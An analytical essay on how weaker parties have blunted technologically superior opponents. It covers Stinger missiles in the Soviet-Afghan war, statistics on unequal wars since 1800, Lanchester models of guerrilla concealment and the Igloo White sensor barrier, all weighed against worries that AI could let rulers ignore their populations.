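# Cheap countermeasures by weaker parties against technological superiority

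## What a cheap countermeasure is and what the argument claims

A cheap countermeasure is an inexpensive tool or practice that a weaker party uses to reduce what an opponent's better technology achieves. For example, guerrillas hide among civilians, insurgents lay roadside bombs, dissidents retype forbidden books, and people encrypt their messages. They all make the opponent's equipment less useful or more expensive to run, without matching it.

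The subject belongs mainly to military history and political theory, but it now also comes up in debates about artificial intelligence. Some people fear that rulers with very capable AI systems could police a country, fight wars and run an economy with little help from the population, and would then have little reason to heed what people want. A common reply is that rulers have held technological leads before, and their opponents kept finding cheap ways around them. The strength of that reply depends on what happened in the earlier cases and on whether the same conditions hold once AI is involved.

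Technological superiority is an advantage that rests on equipment or know-how the opponent cannot match in kind. An air force has it over fighters without aircraft, but a large army does not have it over a small one with the same rifles. A countermeasure reduces what the superior technology achieves without matching it. A rebel group that learns to shoot at helicopters from a hillside has found one, but a group that builds its own air force has not. A countermeasure can also be a tactic that requires buying nothing, such as staying in small groups and moving often. In a Soviet account of the war in Afghanistan, reprinted by the Council for a Livable World, the writers conceded that modern military technology could accomplish very little against small, highly mobile units.

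### Blunting, surviving and winning

Blunting means making the stronger side's technology less effective or more costly to use. A weaker group can do this without defeating the stronger side. It can also survive without blunting the technology, for example by hiding in mountains that aircraft cannot search. Popular accounts often confuse blunting, survival and political victory.

The Soviet war in Afghanistan, which lasted from 1979 to 1989, shows unusually clearly the difference between surviving, denying an enemy a result, and beating its army. Soviet troops and the communist government in Kabul fought rebel groups, the mujahideen, who had no air force and few heavy weapons. *CPSU CC Politburo Meeting Minutes* (1986) records what the Soviet leadership thought of the results after almost seven years. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the deputy defence minister, told his colleagues that Soviet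 soldiers had at some point occupied every piece of land in the country, yet rebels held most of the territory. The army had solved each military problem it met, he said, but "we have lost the battle for the Afghan people." He also thought the army could maintain the situation for a long time. The mujahideen had survived and denied Moscow a result, but they had not beaten its army.

Political victory came later still. Soviet troops left in February 1989, but the Kabul government survived for another three years. Halliday (1999), in *Soviet foreign policymaking and the Afghanistan war*, dates its fall to April 1992, after Moscow and Washington had agreed in September 1991 to cut off aid to both sides. Weitz, in *Moscow's Endgame in Afghanistan*, says the Soviet strategy almost succeeded. The withdrawal turned a war of liberation into a confused civil conflict, the rebels fought poorly in it,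 and their foreign backers began to waver. On his account, the collapse of the Soviet government rescued the rebels' cause. Anyone who counts Afghanistan as a win for cheap countermeasures has to explain how much they contributed to it.

### What "cheap" can mean

The word "cheap" is similarly ambiguous. It can refer to the price of one item or to the total cost of inventing it, making it in quantity, moving it and training people to use it. It can also mean that a countermeasure requires little skill or organisation, so that a few people with little schooling and no headquarters can manage it.

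An item may be cheap in one of these ways but not in another. Two types of missile that foreign governments gave the mujahideen for free show how much the demand on the user matters. The British-made Blowpipe had to be steered by hand, in constant sight of the aircraft, which often left the firing team exposed. Kunkle (2023), in *The Cobra and the Mongoose*, a sceptical history of anti-aircraft missiles in the war, cites a Pakistani intelligence source who could not name one confirmed kill with a Blowpipe after a year of use. The other missile was the American Stinger, which became the most famous weapon of the war.

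A weapon's price also has to be compared with the price of countering it. An expensive weapon may still be worthwhile for the weaker side if the stronger side has to spend far more to respond. Analysts express this comparison as a cost-exchange ratio, which is the amount the defender spends to stop one attack divided by the amount the attacker spends to make it.

### The Stinger missiles

A Stinger with its launcher weighs about thirty-five pounds, and one person can carry and fire it. The missile homes in on an aircraft's heat, so the user can take cover immediately after firing. It could strike from any angle, while older heat-seeking missiles such as the Soviet-made SA-7 worked best from behind the target. American engineers worked on the Stinger from 1967 to 1981. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) supplied the missiles, and Pakistan's Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI) distributed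 them and trained the fighters.

The mujahideen first fired Stinger missiles on 25 September 1986 and brought down three Mi-24 helicopter gunships, using five missiles by Kunkle's count and four according to Hammes (2020), in *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*. Soviet pilots adapted quickly. Helicopter crews flew lower, avoided risky missions and cut back the scope of their operations. Jets flew above the missile's range of about 10,000 feet, which kept them safe but made their bombing much less accurate. *Recent Military Trends and Soviet Perceptions of the War in Afghanistan* (1987), a secret CIA memo dated 31 August, reported higher Soviet and Afghan air losses and less effective air operations, and predicted that Soviet forces would rely more on artillery to compensate. The missiles blunted Soviet air power, and much of that effect came from deterring pilots from flying missions.

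The number of aircraft the missiles destroyed is much less clear. Kunkle gives a Stinger a roughly 20 percent chance of downing an aircraft, against 3 percent for the SA-7, but also reports ISI's count of about 140 hits from 187 missiles fired by August 1987 (75 percent). Not every hit brings down an aircraft, but that hardly explains so wide a gap, and ISI was assessing a programme that it ran. According to the Los Angeles Times, United Nations officials estimated in December 1986 that the Soviets were losing one aircraft a day. At that rate they would have lost 365 in a year, while the official Russian total for the entire war is 446 aeroplanes and helicopters. Either the rate did not last or one of the counts is badly wrong.

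The Stinger's advantage probably did not last. Soviet engineers fitted aircraft with better decoy flares, infrared beacons, devices that spread the heat of the exhaust and sensors that warned of an approaching missile. Kunkle places the Stinger's best period between September 1986 and the summer of 1987, and puts Soviet losses for the whole of 1988 at fewer than fifty aircraft. The adaptation time, meaning how long one side takes to find and field an answer to the other's latest move, was therefore about a year. Even then, Soviet pilots did not fully recover what they had lost, because bombing from high altitude remained inaccurate.

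*Afghanistan and The Stinger Myth* (The Diplomat, 2015) collects some of the much larger claims that followed. Charlie Wilson, the congressman who championed aid to the rebels, said in 1989 that the missile had made Soviet helicopters useless and forced the Russians to fight on foot, where nobody could beat the mujahideen. CBS told viewers in 1988 that the Stinger was "generally credited with having won the war". The idea still has defenders, including Giller (2026), whose *Guerillas, MANPADs, and How to Shift a Conflict* calls the missile's effect game-changing.

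The chronology weakens the claim that the Stinger drove the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan. On 13 November 1986, seven weeks after the first Stinger was fired, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told the CPSU Politburo that the war had to end within one year, or two at most. He also reminded his colleagues that they had settled on a course towards withdrawal in October 1985, eleven months before the first firing. Nobody in the recorded discussion mentioned missiles or aircraft losses. The speakers complained about a border with hundreds of mountain passes, an Afghan army that had as many deserters as conscripts, and peasants who had gained nothing from the revolution. Nine months later the CIA, which had reason to think well of the Stinger programme because it ran it, described Moscow as openly distressed about the missile but doubted that Soviet leaders saw a decisive turn in the war.

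That refutes the claim that the missile made the Soviets start looking for a way out, but it does not show that the missile had no influence. Halliday treats the Soviet involvement as at least eight separate decisions, including whether to withdraw in principle, on what timetable, and whether to leave even if American and Pakistani aid to the rebels continued. Air losses could have influenced the later decisions, but Halliday, writing in 1999, had no records of the 1987 and 1988 Politburo meetings to check this. Kunkle's conclusion that the missile had "little to no impact" on the withdrawal therefore goes slightly beyond the evidence. Wilson and Kunkle nearly agree on what the missile did to helicopters in its first year, and disagree mainly about whether it decided the war.

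### Whether a patron's gift counts

The Stinger meets the definition of a countermeasure, but whether it was cheap depends on who was paying. The mujahideen got it free. The United States had paid for fourteen years of development and agreed to send roughly 1,000 to 1,200 missiles a year, and in the 1990s it offered as much as $100,000 apiece to buy back leftover ones, the Los Angeles Times reports. Two intelligence services also had to do considerable work before a villager could fire one. American officials wanted a four-week training course; ISI cut it to three weeks and taught fighters in batches of twenty because it was short of launching units.

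This dependence delayed the missile's arrival. Pakistan's president at first opposed it because anyone could trace it to Washington, and the CIA hesitated for years while Soviet helicopters dominated the battlefield. When the missiles arrived, many commanders hoarded them for later conflicts, which helps explain why so few were fired.

A gift of this kind is good evidence that a portable weapon can blunt a superior air force, but poor evidence that weaker parties can find cheap answers by themselves, because the mujahideen relied on one superpower to fight another. A sensible test of self-reliance is whether a single supplier can end the supply. The United States could have ended this one at any time, and a population facing its own government may have no rival superpower to ask for weapons.

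### Orwell's rule and a later restatement

The idea that cheap weapons protect ordinary people is much older than the Stinger. Orwell stated it as a rule in his essay *You and the Atom Bomb* (in the British weekly *Tribune*, 19 October 1945). He argued that an age tends towards despotism when its dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, but that "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombing planes inherently tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles and hand grenades inherently democratic ones.

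Orwell cared about manufacture at least as much as price. He wrote that the urgent question about the atomic bomb was how difficult it was to make. Almost any country could produce a flintlock musket, and he credited the musket with the success of the American and French revolutions. The breech-loading rifle was more complex, but scores of countries could make it and it was easy to smuggle, so Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans could fight for their independence, sometimes successfully. After the rifle, he thought, every advance had favoured the state over the individual and industrial countries over the rest. The bomb threatened to complete this shift, because two or three great powers would agree not to use it on each other and would rob everyone else of "all power to revolt". He thought the trend could be reversed only by a method of fighting that did not depend on huge industrial plant.

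He wrote that a simple weapon helps the weak "so long as there is no answer to it", a condition that readers often leave out. Soviet flares and warning sensors provided an answer within about a year.

Afghanistan is a partial exception to the rule. The Soviet Union had tanks, bombers and nuclear weapons, but it withdrew without subduing a poor rural population. However, Orwell allowed for exceptions, and this war had a nuclear superpower on each side, which is close to the world he predicted.

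Cronin (2020), in *Power to the People*, a book on terrorism, restates the hopeful half of Orwell's rule as a danger. She argues that the spread of drones, 3-D printing, AI and other technologies gives ordinary people means of violence that states once monopolised. Law, Avant and colleagues (2021), in *Roundtable XII-14*, a set of scholarly reviews of the book, explain that she distinguishes closed technologies, such as radar and nuclear weapons, to which governments or scientific elites restrict access, from open ones, which anyone can buy, pass on and find new purposes for. Her leading example of an open technology is dynamite, which Alfred Nobel meant for industry and imitators soon sold in as many as 125 varieties. Attackers used what was near, and Hammes cites her finding that the great majority of 1,291 recorded bombings took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory.

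Cronin's other main example, the AK-47 rifle, shows how a closed technology can become open. Soviet leaders adopted it in 1948 and did not share it even with their allies until 1956. Then they let friendly governments build it, Yugoslavia copied it without permission, and factories from Poland to China supplied large numbers of rifles to legal and illegal markets. By that point no single government could cut off the supply, so the AK-47 passes the test that the Stinger fails. The rifle became open through diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first owners to others, and a low price alone would not have been enough. Consumer drones are cheap, yet Law and colleagues note that those from the Chinese firm DJI sent location data back to the manufacturer at every launch.

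In the same roundtable, the political scientist Deborah Avant objects that Cronin underestimates how much new technology helps governments that mean harm. Cronin does not deny that states gain, but she holds that they gain more slowly than ordinary people do. Her 2020 book could not settle whether that is true of the AI systems that came afterwards.

### The sceptical argument

Scepticism here means doubt that AI will free rulers from the need for popular consent. The case for it has three premises and a conclusion:

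1. Weaker parties have repeatedly found cheap answers to superior technology.
2. They could do so because they could hide, because their answers cost less than the stronger side's replies, because knowledge and parts spread, and because the stronger side adapted slowly.
3. General-purpose AI leaves these conditions in place.
4. So rulers cannot count on technology to make ordinary people politically dispensable.

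People are politically dispensable, in this sense, when a ruler loses little by ignoring or coercing them. The conclusion therefore does not require weaker parties to win. It might be enough for their countermeasures to keep blunting the ruler's technology, provided that coercion continues to bring losses the ruler minds. The argument does not apply to a ruler who will accept almost any loss, or to one whose engineers answer each new countermeasure within weeks.

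The argument depends mostly on the second premise, because past successes are weak evidence about the future unless their causes persist. The premise also leaves open whether all four conditions must hold together. They did not all hold in Afghanistan, where Soviet engineers adapted fairly fast and the Stinger spread only where its owners sent or lost it. The rebels still held out, because they could hide and because 50,000 Soviet soldiers could not close the border. If one condition can make up for the absence of another, AI would have to undermine several of them to end the pattern of past successes.

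Premises 1 and 2 can be tested against historical cases, as long as these include failures as well as the famous successes. Testing premise 3 requires evidence about AI itself: how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, lag behind the most capable systems; who can afford the chips to run them; and whether the leader could use its advantage to find hidden opponents and counter their moves before they can make new ones.

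## How often the weaker side wins

Afghanistan is a single war, and it is famous partly because its outcome surprised people. Testing whether weaker parties have repeatedly countered superior technology requires a list of wars compiled without regard to who won. Political scientists have made several such lists, which show how often a much weaker side avoided defeat and in which periods, but not whether it found a countermeasure.

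### Two centuries of unequal wars

Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, listed 197 unequal wars between 1800 and 1998. He measured each side's strength as its population multiplied by the size of its armed forces. He halved the stronger side's figure, because large states have commitments elsewhere, and included the war if the result was at least five times the weaker side's figure. In 1965, the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, against 19 million and 256,000 in North Vietnam, a ratio of roughly fifty to one after the halving. He counted stalemates and unfinished wars as failures by the stronger side.

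He expanded the article into a 2005 book with the same title, and Adrien Schu reproduces its main tables in a review for the French Ministry of Defence. The stronger side won about 141 of the book's 198 wars, or 71 percent. Its success rate fell in every half-century, from 88 percent before 1850 to 49 percent after 1950.

Arreguín-Toft explains both the defeats and the trend by the strategies the two sides choose. The stronger side can attack the enemy's army, or it can try to break the enemy's will by systematically harming civilians, which he calls barbarism. The weaker side can meet the attack in open battle, or it can wage a guerrilla war to wear down the attacker's will. When both sides target armies, or both target will, he calls the war "same-approach" and expects the stronger side's numbers to decide it quickly. When one side targets armies and the other targets will, he calls the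 war "opposite-approach" and expects it to drag on until people in the stronger country lose patience.

In the book, the stronger side won 76.8 percent of 151 same-approach wars but 36.4 percent of 22 opposite-approach wars. The 2001 article has similar figures, with the stronger side winning 76 percent of same-approach wars and the weaker side winning 63 percent of opposite-approach wars. Its appendix also lists 22 opposite-approach wars, of which the stronger side won eight. Opposite-approach wars lasted 4.9 years on average, compared with 2.7 years for same-approach wars.

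| Period | Wars in the book | Stronger side's wins | Opposite-approach wars in the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% | 2 of 34 |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% | 7 of 69 |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% | 5 of 31 |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% | 8 of 36 |

On this theory, guerrilla war does not protect a population from an attacker who is willing to harm civilians or destroy the guerrillas' refuge. Arreguín-Toft's example is the Murid War of 1830 to 1859, in which Muslim fighters in the Caucasus struck Russian columns and then hid in beech forests. The Russians took almost three decades to adapt, eventually felling so many trees that they nearly deforested Chechnya. Their heavy artillery could then reach the mountain strongholds, and resistance soon collapsed.

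### Doubts about the strategy explanation

The weaker side won 14 of the 22 wars in which the two sides used different approaches. If those wars were a random sample, that result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 43 to 80 percent. The contrast with same-approach wars is probably real, but 22 wars are too few to establish that weaker sides usually win when the approaches differ.

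The coding is also open to dispute. Arreguín-Toft writes in a footnote that he coded the American war in Vietnam as opposite-approach, but his appendix lists it as same-approach. Correcting that entry would barely change the success rate. Afghanistan is a bigger problem for his theory, because he lists it as a same-approach war that the stronger side failed to win. Soviet forces had turned to barbarism against guerrillas, so the theory predicts that they should have succeeded. Schu notes that Arreguín-Toft accepts the war as a counterexample. Cianciara (2012), in *How the Strong Lose Wars*, finds the definition of barbarism inconsistent and objects, more basically, that the theory doesn't explain why powerful states so often pick the wrong strategy if every strategy has a known counter. The weaker side's choice is easy to predict, because it rarely has the means for anything but guerrilla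 war.

Strategy also explains little of the trend. Opposite-approach wars rose from 6 to 22 percent of all wars between the first and last periods. If the stronger side had kept winning 76.8 percent of same-approach wars and 36.4 percent of opposite-approach wars throughout, that shift would have lowered its overall success rate by about 7 percentage points, but the rate fell by 39 points. Schu points out that the stronger side's success rate in same-approach wars alone fell from 93 percent before 1850 to 68 percent after 1950, so something else was helping weaker sides.

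The most serious limitation for the sceptical argument is that "strong" here means having a larger population and more troops. The measure of strength does not include technology, although Cambridge University Press presents the book's finding as independent of weapons technology. Arreguín-Toft's list of failures by the stronger side includes the Six-Day War of 1967, which Israel won with an excellent air force, and the war of 1894–95, in which Japan's modern navy beat that of a far more populous China. The smaller side won both wars with good technology, so neither shows a weaker party countering an opponent's technological superiority. The 71 percent therefore measures how often the side with more people and troops won, and only loosely how often the better-equipped side did.

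### Having less at stake

Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, had already argued that powerful states lose such wars when politics at home prevents them from using the strength they still have. This explanation does not depend on choosing the right strategy. The wars in Vietnam and Algeria were limited for the United States and France, which the insurgents could not invade, but total for the insurgents, who faced occupation. At the 1968 peak, American troops in Vietnam made up less than 0.25 percent of the American population. The French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 involved only 3 percent of French forces in Indochina, but it destroyed the government's political ability to send more.

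This account fits Algeria well. French troops destroyed the rebel organisation in Algiers in 1957, partly through torture, and the rebels never regained the military initiative. The torture helped turn French opinion against the war, and France gave up Algeria a few years later.

Arreguín-Toft objects that a state's power is a poor guide to how much it thinks it has at stake. For example, Britain fought two small Boer republics in 1899 because it believed the sea route to India, and with it the empire, depended on southern Africa. He also argues that a constant imbalance in stakes cannot explain why weaker sides won more often over time. Cianciara adds the example of the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia, which Russia won quickly even though Georgia's sovereignty was in danger and Russia's survival was not.

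Mack's explanation works best for a foreign power that can withdraw. A government fighting rebels in its own territory may lose the territory or its hold on power if it stops fighting, and Cianciara excludes civil wars from his study largely for that reason. Several of the best-known victories by weaker sides, including Algeria and Vietnam, are therefore doubtful evidence of what happens when a ruler fights his own population.

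### Armies that lose touch with the population

Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, come closer to testing the effect of technology itself. They collected 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005, counting only guerrilla wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. They counted a government as the winner only if it destroyed the insurgents or ended the war without political concessions. By that standard, the great powers won 81 percent of their wars before the First World War and 40 percent afterwards. Other states' win rate fell from 80 to 33 percent.

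Lyall and Wilson blame mechanisation for states' declining success against insurgents. Until the First World War, armies got most of their food and fodder from the villages around them, by purchase, requisition or looting. This was often brutal, but soldiers learned the local languages, the local quarrels and who might inform on whom. A motorised army needs fuel and spare parts that no village can supply. Its soldiers live on guarded bases, many of them operate or repair machines, and fewer patrol on foot. They learn too little to tell insurgents from civilians, and when they punish the innocent along with the guilty, civilians start to think they would be safer joining the insurgents.

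In wars after 1917, governments with armies in the most mechanised quarter were an estimated 50 percent less likely to win than those in the least mechanised quarter, although the margin of error runs from 7 to 89 percent. States that deployed more than 25 helicopters won 4 of 32 wars, while other states won 41 of 103. The helicopter figures may exaggerate the effect, because governments tend to send helicopters to wars that are already going badly. Lyall and Wilson avoided this problem in their general measure of mechanisation by taking it from the year before each war began. Mechanisation was still linked to fewer government victories when they allowed for differences between decades, so the result does not merely reflect armies acquiring vehicles over the century. National power, measured by such things as army size, population and iron production, predicted victory before 1918 but not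 after. High ground made no detectable difference in any period, although average altitude is a crude measure that misses forests, cities and open borders.

Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 101st Air Assault Division had about 68 soldiers per vehicle and ran 200 to 250 patrols a day, mostly on foot. The 4th Infantry Division had ten soldiers per vehicle and belonged to a task force that had 75 percent more soldiers than the 101st but averaged 169 patrols a day, mostly in vehicles. Officers from the lighter units said they knew the shopkeepers, imams and alleys of their districts. This evidence is only suggestive, as Lyall and Wilson acknowledge. They surveyed 25 soldiers, and Wilson had served in Iraq as a divisional chief of plans.

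MacDonald (2013), in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, challenged explanations based on the structure of armies and tested a political one on colonial revolts. According to a summary by START, a research centre at the University of Maryland, he found that colonial governments were significantly more likely to lose after 1918. He argues that this was because empire was losing legitimacy, rebels could get outside support more easily, and governments found it harder to find local allies. Some of his evidence is weaker, since neither the growth of a state's empire nor the size of the leading powers' empires had a statistically significant effect in his full model.

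MacDonald's findings do not refute the mechanisation argument, because armies acquired vehicles in the same decades that empires lost their legitimacy. The two accounts also overlap, since in both a government does badly when local people stop helping it. In MacDonald's main case, Britain's nineteenth-century wars against the Xhosa in South Africa, the British succeeded partly because they recruited local soldiers and police who knew the country. Neither account shows whether a government could get that knowledge by other means.

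### Foreign help and nationalism

Lyall and Wilson estimated that governments were 87 percent less likely to defeat insurgents who had both material aid and a refuge in a neighbouring country than insurgents who had neither. This estimate is also imprecise, but the effect appeared in every period they examined. Arreguín-Toft found that weaker sides without outside support were still three times more likely to win when the two sides used opposite approaches than when they used the same one. Foreign help therefore explains only part of the weaker side's success, but a population without it should not expect to win as often as the average weaker side.

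Nationalism probably also explains part of the trend. After the First World War, but not before it, foreign occupiers were an estimated 59 percent less likely to win than governments fighting at home. Lyall and Wilson take this as a sign that mass literacy and the idea of self-determination had given occupied peoples a common cause. It also means that some of the weaker side's success came from a willingness to suffer rather than from countermeasures, and a home-grown ruler may not provoke that willingness to the same degree.

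### The failures that drop out of sight

Writers on cheap countermeasures tend to start from wars the weaker side won, such as Afghanistan or Vietnam, and work back to what it did right. This creates a selection effect, because those wars are not typical of all cases. Many losers did similar things, and many others never found anything that worked.

At Omdurman in Sudan, in September 1898, followers of the Mahdist state charged across open ground at an Anglo-Egyptian army with machine guns, artillery and gunboats. More than 10,000 of them died, compared with fewer than fifty of their opponents. They were brave and numerous, and their movement had defeated Egyptian and British efforts there in the 1880s, but they could not counter the newer weapons. Mack quotes the historian Edward Katzenbach's judgement that European armies did so well because their opponents chose to die "with glory, with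 honor, en masse, and in vain."

The Tamil Tigers, who fought for a separate state in Sri Lanka, are a harder case because they did find countermeasures, including suicide bombers, small attack boats and light aircraft. They held off a much larger state for a quarter of a century. Arreguín-Toft lists their war from 1983 to 1990 as a failure by the stronger side, which was fair when he wrote. The Sri Lankan army destroyed them in May 2009, with heavy loss of civilian life. By then the Tigers were governing and defending territory, which gave the army a fixed target. Lyall and Wilson left out wars that were still unresolved at the start of 2006, so neither count shows that the Tigers' countermeasures eventually failed.

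Ethiopia defeated Italy at Adwa in March 1896 by matching its weapons, so the battle is a case of diffusion rather than of a countermeasure, though it is sometimes described as a triumph of the weak over the well-armed. Emperor Menelik II had spent years buying modern rifles and artillery from Europeans, including the Italians, and his army greatly outnumbered theirs. He won a pitched battle, which a weaker side should lose under Arreguín-Toft's theory. Ethiopia had lost its advantage by 1935, when Italy invaded again with aircraft and poison gas and conquered the country within a year.

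The lists are also incomplete. Lyall and Wilson found 105 insurgencies before 1900, which they think is surely too few, especially where a government wiped out the rebels and their whole society and left little record. The threshold of 1,000 battle deaths excludes risings that the police broke up in the first week, as well as those that nobody attempted because they looked hopeless.

### What the first premise can claim

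Stronger sides won about 71 percent of the unequal wars since 1800, and some of the rest were stalemates or wars in which the smaller side had excellent weapons. The premise is therefore wrong if it means that weaker parties usually win, but it holds up better if it means that superior force has often failed to settle the conflict. Since the First World War, governments have won outright in well under half of the guerrilla wars that reached 1,000 deaths, and in the others they had to make at least some concessions. Concessions are enough to support the sceptical argument, because a ruler who must bargain with rebels has not made them politically dispensable.

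It is uncertain how much of this record is due to cheap countermeasures. Lyall and Wilson's results fit well with the effect of hiding among civilians, whose impact on firepower theorists have modelled mathematically. Foreign aid, nationalism and the option of going home also contributed, and no one has measured how much each mattered. The counts also include only rebels who survived long enough to fight a war, so they provide no evidence about a ruler who can find and arrest opponents before they organise.

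## Guerrilla concealment against superior firepower

Guerrillas survive against a better-armed enemy mainly by staying hidden. An army needs to find people before it can shoot them, so concealment makes all its guns and aircraft less useful, and hiding takes few resources. This fits Lyall and Wilson's account of why mechanised armies do badly against insurgents. A simple mathematical model shows how much difference hiding can make.

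### Deitchman's model

In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations describing how two forces wear each other down. Seymour Deitchman, an American defence analyst, adapted them to guerrilla war in his 1962 paper *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare*. He assumed that the guerrillas can see the soldiers without being seen.

Let G be the number of guerrillas and R the number of soldiers. Each guerrilla aims at a visible target and hits soldiers at a steady rate g, so the soldiers lose gG people a day. The soldiers fire into an area where they believe guerrillas are hiding. Their chance of hitting one depends on how many are there, so the guerrillas lose rRG people a day, where r measures the effectiveness of each soldier's unaimed fire:

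dR/dt = −gG

dG/dt = −rRG

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and cancels G, which leaves dR/dG = g/(rR), or rR dR = g dG. Integrating both sides shows that gG − rR²/2 stays constant throughout the war. If gG is greater than rR²/2 at the start, the guerrillas win, because the difference stays positive and it could not be positive if G reached zero.

Suppose 100 guerrillas face 1,000 soldiers, and g is 0.01 a day, so each guerrilla hits one soldier every hundred days on average. The guerrillas' side of the comparison, gG, is 1. If r is 0.000001, the soldiers' side is 0.000001 × 1,000,000 / 2, or 0.5. The guerrillas win although the soldiers outnumber them ten to one, and 50 of them are still alive when the last soldier falls, a little over four years later. If better information raises r tenfold, the soldiers' side rises to 5 and the guerrillas lose, though slightly more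 than doubling r would be enough to defeat them.

Guerrillas can make themselves harder to hit, without buying anything, by hiding among more civilians or spreading over a larger area. Kress (2014), in *Analytic Modeling of Insurgencies*, divides the soldiers' effectiveness by the size of the civilian population, so guerrillas in a population twice as large are half as easy to hit. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, says that unaimed fire loses effectiveness in proportion to the area over which the enemy spreads out.

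### When both sides can aim

If the soldiers can see their targets too, the guerrillas lose aR people a day, where a is the number of guerrillas that one soldier hits in a day. The quantity gG² − aR² then stays constant, so each side's strength grows with the square of its numbers. If each soldier shoots as well as each guerrilla, a is also 0.01, and the guerrillas' strength is 100 while the soldiers' is 10,000.

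| Situation | Guerrillas' side | Soldiers' side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers fire blind, r = 0.000001 | 1 | 0.5 | Guerrillas win, 50 survive |
| Soldiers fire blind, r = 0.00001 | 1 | 5 | Soldiers win, about 894 survive |
| Both sides aim, a = 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 | Soldiers win, about 995 survive |

Hiding helps the guerrillas in two ways. At the start of the first case, a soldier hits only 0.0001 guerrillas a day, a hundredth as many as if he could see them. This reduction alone would make the two sides equal. The guerrillas win because the soldiers' fire also becomes less effective as fewer guerrillas remain. In *Lanchester Models for Irregular Warfare*, Kress (2020) calculates that to offset this second effect, the soldiers must either double their individual kill rate or start with about 41 percent more people.

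Partial information falls between these cases. By Kress's figures, an army that knows where half the guerrillas are needs a kill rate less than 25 percent higher to be evenly matched, while one that knows where a tenth are needs a rate more than 65 percent higher. Kress concludes that a small rise in kill rate is worth more than a proportionate rise in information. His comparison fixes the kill rate at the start of the war, so information only keeps it from falling later. The worked example seems to conflict with his conclusion because soldiers who can hardly find anyone to begin with gain much more from information, which also raises their starting rate.

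The model is better for reasoning about concealment than for forecasting wars. Marvin Schaffer, who extended it in 1968 in *Lanchester Models of Guerrilla Engagements*, warned that such equations could not predict the outcome of an insurgency. Real forces recruit, retreat and negotiate, and few fight to the last person. MacKay reports that Lanchester's equations fit the records rather poorly even for conventional battles such as Kursk, the 1943 tank battle. Deitchman expected regular armies to beat guerrillas if they chose suitable weapons, tactics and group sizes, though he thought they would generally still need to outnumber them heavily.

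### Civilian deaths and new recruits

Deitchman's equations leave out civilians whom soldiers hit by mistake. *Why Defeating Insurgencies Is Hard* (Kress and Szechtman, 2009) adds them. In its model, soldiers with poor intelligence miss guerrillas and harm civilians, some of whose relatives and neighbours then join the insurgency. The insurgency therefore gains more recruits as the army fires more without knowing its targets.

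A small number of recruits can be enough to replace the guerrillas' losses. If only one in every hundred people soldiers hit was a guerrilla, the soldiers would be a hundred times less effective than with clear sight, as in the first case above. They would hit 99 civilians for each guerrilla, so the guerrillas could replace all their losses with one new recruit for every 99 civilian casualties. If better intelligence raised the share of guerrillas among those hit to one in ten, the guerrillas would need one recruit for every nine civilian casualties.

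In a 2014 survey, Kress concluded from the model that, under reasonable assumptions, a government with imperfect information can never eradicate the insurgents, only contain them. It can do this by fighting at a low level, but then a small change in the balance of forces could bring it down quickly. Fighting at a high level is more stable. Kress cited Afghanistan and Syria as wars that confirmed the prediction of containment, but both governments have since fallen, Afghanistan's in 2021 and Syria's in 2024.

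The conclusion depends on how people respond to civilian deaths. In *The planar Lanchester model of insurgent warfare*, Aghaieebeiklavasani and Rokni Lamouki (2025) argue that recruitment may begin only after harm to civilians passes some threshold, and may level off or fall when it becomes severe. They mention Guatemala and El Salvador, where brutal campaigns cut insurgents off from the population. They warn that the link between civilian deaths and radicalisation needs evidence in each case. A ruler willing to terrorise a population might therefore escape the trap Kress and Szechtman describe, much as Arreguín-Toft expected barbarism to work against guerrillas.

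### Igloo White

During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to use electronics to find hidden enemy forces. North Vietnam supplied its forces in the South along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and paths through the jungles of Laos. North Vietnamese trucks travelled in darkness, under trees and in bad weather. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White*, the Air Force turned to sensors because Laos was neutral and the United States would not send large numbers of ground troops there.

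By 1966, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had lost faith in bombing North Vietnam. That year he asked the Jasons, a group of university scientists who advised the Pentagon, to study a barrier against infiltration. They proposed placing mines and battery-powered sensors along the trail and sending aircraft to attack whatever the sensors detected. Deitchman later recalled that summer's work in *An Insider's Account*.

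The system began operating in late 1967 under the name Igloo White. According to the Air & Space Forces Association's *Igloo White* (2004), aircraft dropped about 20,000 sensors, most of which detected sound or ground vibrations. Other aircraft circled overhead and relayed the signals to a centre in Thailand, where two of the most powerful computers then available helped analysts track each convoy's speed and direction. Strike aircraft could sometimes arrive within five minutes. An Air Force officer said in 1971 that the enemy had once had darkness and trees on his side, but "now he has nothing."

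McNamara had expected the electronic barrier to cost about $1 billion. Nalty (2005), in *The War against Trucks*, an official Air Force history, puts the cost at about $2 billion to set up and at least as much again to run. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 6,000 trucks in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in the next and 20,000 in 1970–71. On these figures, the United States spent roughly $110,000 on the system for each truck claimed in those three seasons.

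Many officials did not believe the claims. Senate subcommittee staff pointed out that the total for the last year far exceeded the number of trucks the embassy believed North Vietnam had. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted pilots' claims by 75 percent, which would raise the cost to about $440,000 a truck. Eduard Mark, an Air Force historian, later found that the claims roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam had imported, so they may be more accurate than the critics thought. But the published figures do not show how many of the trucks the sensors had found. The AC-130 gunship, the most effective aircraft against trucks, carried its own sensors and mostly found its own targets.

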